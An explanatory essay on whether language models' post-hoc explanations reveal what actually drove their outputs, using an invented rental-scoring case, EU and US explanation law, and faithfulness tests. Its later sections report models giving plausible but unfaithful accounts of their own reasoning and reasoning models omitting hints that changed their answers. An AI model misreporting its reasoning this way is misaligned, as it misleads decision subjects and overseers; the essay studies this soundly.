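# Do post-hoc explanations of language model outputs inform the people they affect?

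## What is a post-hoc explanation, and whom should it inform?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Organisations use such models to answer questions, summarise records and score applications. Anyone who receives an answer or a score from one can ask why, and the model will usually reply in clear, confident prose. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that comes after it. The same model or another one may write the explanation, or a separate method may compute it.

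Programs that explain their outputs are older than language models. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could explain a diagnosis by listing the hand-written rules that had contributed to it. The list was accurate because those rules had produced the diagnosis. A language model doesn't generate its outputs from hand-written rules, so it can't provide such a list.

### How a language model produces an output

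The software follows the same steps to produce a credit score as it does to produce a poem. It first splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic combine these numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so each new token depends on all the earlier ones, as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues describe in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025). For an input x and output tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole output is p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), continued to the last token.

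The fixed numbers in the arithmetic are the model's parameters. Training adjusts billions of them until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. What the model has learned is spread across them, and no single parameter stands for "income" or "late payment". Someone with a full copy of the parameters could repeat the calculation exactly and still not know why one applicant scored lower than another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the strategies these models learn as inscrutable even to their developers. Anthropic's researchers have tools for examining the computation, but in 2025 these captured only a fraction of it, and a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

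### An invented rental case

Suppose Joan Pereira applies to rent a flat at $1,500 a month, and the property company passes her application to a language model. The application shows an income of $3,900 a month, seven months in her current job, a good reference from her last landlord, her previous address, and a four-month gap in her address history. The company instructs the model to give a score from 0 to 100 for how likely she is to pay on time, followed by a short explanation. The company rejects anyone who scores below 60.

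The model gives Pereira a score of 48 and writes: "The applicant's income is low relative to the rent, and her current employment is recent. These factors indicate an elevated risk of missed payments." A leasing agent reads this, rejects the application and forwards the explanation to Pereira.

### The main kinds of explanation

The agent forwarded a self-explanation, which is an explanation in ordinary language that a model writes of its own output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the model as first drawing an answer ŷ from p(ŷ | x) and then drawing an explanation z from p(z | x, ŷ). The answer is therefore fixed before the explanation begins, and the model uses that answer to write the explanation.

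To produce a reasoning trace, the model first writes intermediate text r from p(r | x) and then an answer from p(ŷ | x, r), so the trace can influence the answer. Pereira's might read, "Income is 2.6 times the rent, a little low. The address gap is unexplained. Around 48." A trace is not strictly post-hoc, since it precedes the answer, but people read it as an explanation, and a coherent trace can still rationalise an answer that other factors determined. Users may also get only a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers, describes an interface that returns the model's reasoning state in encrypted form, along with an optional summary that may be empty.

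Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, for example "address gap −14, income −3, landlord's reference +5". The simplest methods delete or replace one part of the input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Others fit a simple model to the language model's behaviour on variations of one input, or average a part's contribution over many combinations of parts. Scores for single words can miss connections between them. Sun gives the example of a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Highlighting "Rodney", "California" and "USA" does not show that the model matched "the most populous county" in the claim with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence, so some methods score pairs of phrases instead.

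A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the decision: "With an income of $4,600 a month, the score would have been 61." A method can find such a change by running altered applications through the model until the score crosses the threshold. A model can also write the sentence without anyone having run the altered application, and Pereira could not tell which had happened.

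Finally, a language model can write up a decision that another system made. Suppose a conventional scoring program had produced the 48 and listed the factors behind it, and the language model had only drafted the letter: "Our scoring system identified a gap in your address history." *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which detectors determine the cause of an incident and a language model states that cause and the evidence for it in plain language. The facts about the decision exist before the model writes, so a reader has something to check the text against. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may over-interpret the results it receives, leave parts out, or invent causal claims.

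### Reasons for an answer and causes of an output

Someone who asks "Why did Pereira score 48?" may want considerations that make 48 a sensible score, or may want to know what made the model produce it. Philosophers draw a similar line for human action between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then defended the tax by talking about obesity, her argument could be sound but would not reveal why she introduced it.

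It is debatable how far talk of reasons fits a machine. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of how a system that presumably lacks mental states could have reasons. For a language model, a plainer contrast is between the reasons an answer is correct and what caused the model to give it. The causes may lie in the input, the company's instructions or the effects of training, and they need not be anything a person would count as a reason.

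Suppose that Pereira would have scored 66 without the address gap, and that her income and her seven months in the job hardly affected the score. The explanation she received would still give reasonable grounds for caution, since landlords do consider income and employment, but it would omit the gap, which made the difference. An explanation can therefore give reasons that support an answer without identifying any of the causes of the output.

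Prompts often invite a model to justify its answer rather than explain what caused it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares explanations from different sources, uses an instruction to explain "why the answer follows from the context" for self-explanations. For text based on feature attributions, the instruction is to explain "why the model predicted the answer". A model could follow the first instruction perfectly without mentioning what caused its prediction.

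Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a self-explanation cannot supply the causes of an output, however well someone asks for them. The model generates the explanation in another run of the same program, by predicting next tokens that suit the request. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the parameters or the activations (the intermediate values in the calculation) behind the original output. If the model cannot access these while it writes, Sarkar reasons, its text cannot reflect them. He calls the result an "exoplanation", because it stands outside the thing it appears to explain.

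The later run that produces the explanation takes in the original input again, along with the answer, so it might reuse some of what drove the answer. Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) leaves open whether it does. The second computation may not involve whatever produced the decision, and may build a story from the answer alone. But when an explanation omits a known cause, that doesn't prove the second computation ignored it, because a model might use a factor without naming it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models can learn to describe their internal workings, and that a model's access to itself gives it an advantage over other models in doing so. Sarkar's argument is therefore best read as a reason not to assume that a self-explanation reports causes, since it doesn't show that no self-explanation could.

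One defence of explanations that only give reasons is that people cannot observe the workings of their own brains either. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares people and models in this respect: both justify an answer in terms of its content, by giving considerations that would make sense of it. This is a fair point about what people normally want from each other, but it doesn't help Pereira much if she needs to know what lowered her score.

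### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

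An explanation of mental arithmetic can be plausible or faithful without being both. In March 2025 Anthropic reported how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum, a parallel path works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. That description is plausible but unfaithful. An account of the parallel paths would be much more faithful, but few people would recognise it as a way of doing sums. Anthropic suggests that the two differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

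Training on human explanations can produce this pattern more generally. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate text generator learns from examples of human explanations and then writes one for each decision. The training rewards text that resembles what a person would write, whether or not it reflects how the system reached the decision. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

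Even a careful reader cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots its faulty reasoning.

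Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or even for a single input, rather than simply whether it is faithful. For Pereira, a sentence that named the address gap and left out a dozen minor influences would probably be faithful enough.

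### The user and the decision subject

The leasing agent and Pereira both read the explanation of Pereira's score. The agent is a user, a person who reads an output and must decide whether to rely on it. Pereira is a decision subject, a person someone makes a decision about with a model's help. Both are affected persons in the broad sense. The property company, which chose to use the model, is the deployer.

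In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) split the roles more finely, separating operators, who feed a system its inputs and receive its outputs, from executors, who make the decisions. In their example of a loan application, customer-facing staff operate the system, senior staff set the rules for the decision, and the applicant is the decision subject. A driver who uses a route-planning app fills all of these roles at once, so an explanation that serves the driver as a user also serves them as a decision subject. This may be why the difference is easy to overlook.

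The agent must judge whether 48 is a sound score for this application. She can open the file, read the good reference, call the last landlord, or run the model again. An explanation helps her if it points to something she can check or shows that the model misread a document. Her question is mostly about reasons, but causes matter too. If she learned that the address gap had determined the score, she could ask Pereira about the gap.

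Pereira sees less and has more at stake. She may not see the instructions, the cut-off score or the data the model received. According to Tomsett and colleagues, decision subjects want to know the reasons for a decision either out of curiosity or to change or challenge it. They add that a loan applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score next time. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites the argument that people cannot correct a wrong decision when they cannot see the incorrect data or reasoning behind it.

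The interests of the two sides can conflict. A lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it, and a property company could have the same worry about Pereira. Developers and regulators also use explanations for their own purposes. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that use them, found that explanations went mainly to engineers and data scientists, ahead of end users. Language models have since made it easy to attach a paragraph of explanation to every decision and send it to the applicant, but that paragraph may contain only what the company's own staff wanted to know.

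### Three separate tests

An explanation can be true of the model, help the reader judge the output, and help the reader act. Plausibility is not a fourth criterion, because a text can be convincing without meeting any of these three.

Whether an explanation is true of the model depends on what caused the output, and sometimes a stated reason is specific enough to check. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, examines cases where a model says it rejected an option because its profile lacked some fact. One can add the fact, ask again and see whether the choice changes. The equivalent for Pereira would be to resubmit her application with a higher income.

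An explanation can help people judge an output without being true of the model. In Sarkar's example, a system writes spreadsheet formulas on request. The user needs to know what the formula does, and can test that against the spreadsheet without knowing what happened inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. An explanation can also be true of the model and not help with judging the output. "Address gap −14" may be true of the model, but the agent still can't learn from it whether people with gaps in their address history miss more rent.

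Opinions differ on whether an explanation must be faithful to help someone act. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and this seems right for a second application. If the explanation cites Pereira's income but the gap caused the rejection, she would waste a year by waiting for a pay rise. Yet an unfaithful explanation can still be useful to her. If it gave her income as $2,900, she could point out the mistake and ask for a fresh decision, even if the wrong figure had no effect on the score. And a faithful explanation may identify nothing she can change. If her previous address lowered the score, she could not change where she had lived, though she might well want to dispute the use of it.

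## What does the law require an explanation to tell the person affected?

What the property company must tell Pereira depends on where she lives. In the European Union, she could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and perhaps in future on the AI Act of 2024. The United States has no general equivalent, but since the 1970s lenders there have had to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

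### The dispute over the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides how to use personal data, and the data subject is the person the data describe. Article 22 gives data subjects a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller can still make such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, where a law authorises them, or where the data subject has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the data subject obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

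Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, the controller must provide information without being asked, and under Article 15 a person can ask for it. For automated decisions, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase comes from Recital 71, which includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards a person should have. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rights by themselves, so lawyers have long disagreed about whether the GDPR grants this one. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it gave no right to have an individual decision explained, and that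 a controller only had to describe in general terms how its system worked. Part of their argument was that the duties in Articles 13 and 14 usually arise before there is any decision to explain, and that Article 15 repeats their wording. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is only meaningful if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

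Pereira would learn much more under one of these readings than the other. A general description might tell her that the company uses a language model to assess income, employment and references, but it would not tell her why she scored 48. France and Hungary avoided the problem by writing an explicit right to explanation into their national laws, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note in *The explanation dialogues*.

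### The Court's answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her any more because of a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not allow her to understand how the score was produced. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had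 already done enough, although it had supplied nothing further, so CK sued again.

The Vienna court that heard this second case saw clear signs that the firm's information was untrue. According to that information, CK had a very good credit standing, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she could not pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought that CK needed to see the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether a person must receive enough information to determine whether the decision was based on what the controller had told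 her.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced, because people who don't understand the reasons for an automated decision can't effectively contest it. The controller must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

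The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling Pereira what her score would have been without the gap in her address history.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, so a fluent account of some other procedure would not meet the legal standard. The Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had arrived at the real assessment, and held that any difference between that assessment and the result the company had given CK was part of the logic it had to explain. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and its formal answer gives the data subject no right to the material she would need to verify the explanation herself.

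The judgment is firmer on trade secrets. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data where this would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. A judge or regulator can therefore see material that the applicant can't, but the purpose is to decide what to disclose. The ruling doesn't require anyone to run the system again to check whether the explanation is right.

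### What legal experts made of sample explanations

A legal standard based on what a person can understand and use leaves developers unsure which explanations would meet it. State and colleagues asked specialists in law and AI about this, using an example in which a bank's automated system decides on a credit application. The participants saw explanations from several existing methods, including SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, and methods that present similar applicants who received a different outcome. Nine people gave valid responses to a questionnaire, and six took part in interviews.

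The participants found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They had mixed views on legal compliance, and State and colleagues could not name any method that complied with the GDPR. The experts judged explanations by whether they would allow someone to exercise their rights, and the Court of Justice later reasoned the same way. The study also raises the possibility that controllers and data subjects want different things from an explanation.

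Nine hand-picked experts and one credit example can't establish how courts would rule. The explanations also came from separate methods, and the same experts might well have found fluent paragraphs written by a language model easier to understand. That would improve only plausibility, since a lawyer is no better able than any other reader to tell from the text whether the explanation is faithful.

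### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's explanation rules apply to decisions made solely by automated means, so a company can try to avoid them by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap. It gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The text doesn't include the word "solely", so the right still applies when a human makes the decision.

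The person must ask the deployer, which in Pereira's case is the property company, not the developer of the language model. The system must be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" mean that the applicant does not have to prove the harm before asking.

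The deployer then owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. Both concern the decision at least as much as the model, so a company could describe at length how its staff used a score and say little about how the model produced it. National or EU law may make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

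The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives as the Act's general start date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. According to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus neither amends Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, nor lists it among the postponed provisions, so the general start date applies to it.

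In practice, Article 86 probably has nothing to apply to yet. Article 6(2), which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, and the law firm William Fry reports in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm its postponement to December 2027. Annex III alone doesn't settle which systems are high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and that provision is postponed too. An applicant therefore couldn't settle the matter by arguing that Annex III already exists and that a system on the list is easy to recognise. The better reading is that the Omnibus in effect delays Article 86 until 2 December 2027, although this is an inference from how the provisions fit together.

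Some applicants may have to wait longer. For high-risk systems already in service before the new date, Article 111(2), as amended, applies the Act to operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Operators include deployers, and the provision makes no exception for Article 86. On its wording, a company that put a scoring system into use in 2026 and left it unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

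The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), a federation of national consumer groups, wants official guidelines to clarify the vague parts of Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should carry over to the AI Act. BEUC says an explanation should give the purpose of the system, the specific data used, and how these led to the outcome. It should also enable the consumer to spot a breach of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give reasons for refusing within a short deadline.

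The link to complaints is the most useful part of the proposal, since an authority can demand records that a consumer can't. But a single letter is unlikely to tell a rejected tenant that a system was poorly validated, unless the company chooses to admit it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) did not take up BEUC's requests, because they cover only which systems are high-risk and leave deployers' obligations to later guidance.

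### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders work under a narrower and more concrete rule. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant a statement of specific reasons or tell them that they can request one. The statement must give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't meet this requirement just by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score.

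Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the lender used a scoring system, it may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how that factor relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may simply list "length of residence" as a reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

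In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that these duties apply however complex the lender's model is. A lender could not claim that its algorithm was too opaque to yield reasons, or choose the closest item on a sample form when the real reason was something else. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Whatever weight the two circulars now carry, the duty to give specific principal reasons comes from the regulation.

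Colorado's legislature tried to extend a similar duty beyond credit with Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, which covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about housing, employment, lending and other important matters. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer would have to disclose the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the type and source of the data it processed. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 while its members disagreed over a rewrite. The 2024 wording therefore shows what lawmakers thought such a notice should contain, but it may not match what Colorado law requires today.

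### The rental case under each standard

The two sentences Pereira received mention her income and her recent employment, but not the address gap that cost her the flat.

Under the GDPR, the company might first object that a leasing agent made the decision, but that objection looks weak. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The facts differ because Pereira's company produced its own score, but it rejects everyone below 60, so the agent had nothing left to decide. If the objection failed, the company would have to explain the procedure it actually applied. The two sentences don't meet that standard because they don't reveal that the company used her address history.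 "Without the gap in your address history, you would have scored 66" would come much closer.

Pereira has no way to discover the failure, however. CK's court grew suspicious because a very good score contradicted a refusal, but Pereira's explanation fits her rejection. She could complain to the supervisory authority, which has the power to obtain all the information it needs from the company, but it is not obvious what the authority should ask for. Dun & Bradstreet had a formula whose factors and values an expert could list, whereas the property company has a prompt, an application and a model with billions of parameters. The authority could have someone rerun the application without the gap, but neither the GDPR nor the judgment requires this or specifies how large a change in the score would show that an explanation was false.

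Article 86 might not cover her. Annex III does not list private letting, but it does include systems that evaluate creditworthiness, and predicting whether someone will pay rent on time is similar. If the article did apply, the two sentences would fall short because they don't mention that an AI system produced a score or that the company rejects anyone below 60. The company could fix this by adding a sentence about its procedure, without correcting the false reasons. Pereira could argue that a false explanation is not meaningful, but Article 86 does not specify how anyone would establish that it was false.

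The 2024 Colorado text would have covered her directly, since it included housing. The notice would have had to state the type and source of the data, so it might have mentioned her address history. That would have given her something to look into even if the stated reasons were wrong, but it would not have told her that the gap was decisive.

Regulation B would not normally help a tenant, because a federal appeals court held in *Laramore v. Ritchie Realty* (2005) that a typical residential lease is not a credit transaction. If Pereira had been applying for a loan, the model's two sentences would look like a proper notice. They give only two reasons, income and length of employment, and both are specific and standard for refusing credit. But they would still break the rule, because they leave out the principal reason. The commentary suggests that a lender can find the principal reasons by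 comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of other applicants. That works for a scorecard, which awards points for each factor, but a language model produces only the total. A lender that wanted to give the true reasons would have to find them by experiment, and one that just forwarded the model's text would not know whether it had complied.

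## Does the explanation name what actually moved the output?

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that the reasoning behind a language model's output is usually unknown, so researchers rely on experiments to check an explanation. They edit the input to make a counterfactual version, run both versions through the model and compare the outputs. If the edit changed the output, a faithful explanation should mention what they edited. Unlike some other tests, this one doesn't require readers to predict the model's next output from the explanation.

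### Erasing the highlighted words

Feature attributions are the easiest explanations to test, since they point to words in the input and a program can delete those words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that later researchers treat as standard. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer when it reads the full input x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights. Then:

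comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the highlighted words drove the answer, deleting them should make the model much less confident, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should leave its confidence about the same, so sufficiency, despite its name, should be close to zero. DeYoung and colleagues illustrate this with a question that a model answers with "Forest". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of "Forest" is 0.90 for the full question, 0.30 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85), both good results.

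Most attribution methods score every word, so the tester has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent and averaged the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, included as a baseline, 0.129 for attention weights, which control how much each token in a model draws on the others, and 0.187 for a method that fits a simple model to variations of the input. The attention weights agreed better than the fitted model with the evidence that people had marked in the reviews, so their highlights were more plausible even though they were less faithful.

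When words are deleted, a model may lose confidence because the important words are gone or because what remains is no longer a sentence. To separate these effects, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares every explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. In its worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive, and gives an empty review 0.50. The attribution method selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words alone give a probability of 0.72. They therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the full review's increase over the empty one. If they preserve more than 46 of the 50 random sets do, the explanation has a win rate of 92%.

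Basu and Chakraborty then edit the text a second way, keeping the highlighted words but filling the other positions with words from other reviews, which preserves the text's length. In the same example, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability falls to 0.61, and the win rate drops to 68%. The same explanation of the same model now looks weak, although it looked strong under the first edit.

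The test covered seven models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, four English tasks and two attribution methods, for a total of 56 combinations. One method used attention weights, and the other used gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each token would change the output. When words were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, meaning that the highlighted words usually preserved the output less well than random words did. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18, often because they gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Only two of the 18 fell below 40%, so most were only slightly worse than random, but that is still a poor result for methods meant to find the words that matter.

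The two ways of editing sometimes gave very different results. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% when words were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced with other words. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty consider such agreement between the two methods stronger evidence of faithfulness.

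They also compared their method with the older one on the reasoning traces of ten larger models, erasing steps of reasoning instead of words. The two methods gave different results for comprehensiveness in 44% of cases. In nearly all of these, the older measure was favourable and the comparison with random steps was not. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for random highlights.

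### Inserting a word

Erasure doesn't suit a self-explanation, which often contains words that appear nowhere in the input. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, add words to the input instead. In one of their examples, a model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and must say whether this supports or contradicts the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers that it does neither, because "Not all men are tall." When the testers change "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answers that the statement is contradicted and explains, "A man is not a tall person." The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

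Atanasova and colleagues looked for such words by training a second model to propose insertions and by trying random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four versions of a small language model on three tasks. The worst version on each task failed on 37%, 52% and 59% of the examples. An example counted as a failure if any one of up to 32 insertions changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. A longer search would probably have found more failures, and an explanation that passed may have done so only because the search was weak. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

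The second test, which resembles a sufficiency test, builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. One model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first. On a common-sense task, this test found unfaithful explanations in up to 40% of the examples.

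Other researchers have kept using inserted words. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares ways of producing explanations by trying 20 inserted adjectives or adverbs on each example. The words are easy to generate, but few resemble anything a person would worry about in a real decision. A tenant who was refused a flat, for example, has little reason to fear that the word "blue" affected the decision.

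### Planting a cue

A planted cue is a hint that may well sway a model but is a poor reason for an answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added such hints to prompts. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, followed the hints and wrote step-by-step reasoning that never mentioned them.

Chua and Evans ran the test on newer models. They first gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B", and kept only the questions on which the model switched to B. On a question about which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, the model chose the correct answer, Mississippian, without the cue and Hohokam with it. Another language model then checked the reasoning trace for an acknowledgment that the cue had changed the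 answer. Repeating the professor's opinion was not enough. A trace that included "I should respect the professor's choice" passed, while one with only the claim that the Hohokam had built the mounds failed.

DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained to reason at length before answering, acknowledged the professor 59% of the time. The corresponding model without that training did so 7% of the time. When the cue was a user's follow-up, "Are you sure?", every model's acknowledgment rate was close to zero. Some of these failures may not be real, because the models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason. But they typically switched answers 10% to 30% of the time in response to a cue, so chance can explain only some of the switches.

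The best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% for a leaked answer key but only 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

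Young also tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8%. The same model has therefore scored 59%, 39% and 75% on three versions of one test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that his judge counted more as an acknowledgement, and that the provider might have updated the model. A figure like 39% therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and it doesn't measure the share of a lender's explanations that are honest.

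Young's most relevant result for an affected person is that the final answers, which people usually see, mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning traces did. A rough keyword count found some mention of it in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the task was only to choose between four options, so there was little reason for an answer to include what influenced it. Whatever the reason, someone who received the answer without the trace would usually not have learned about the hint.

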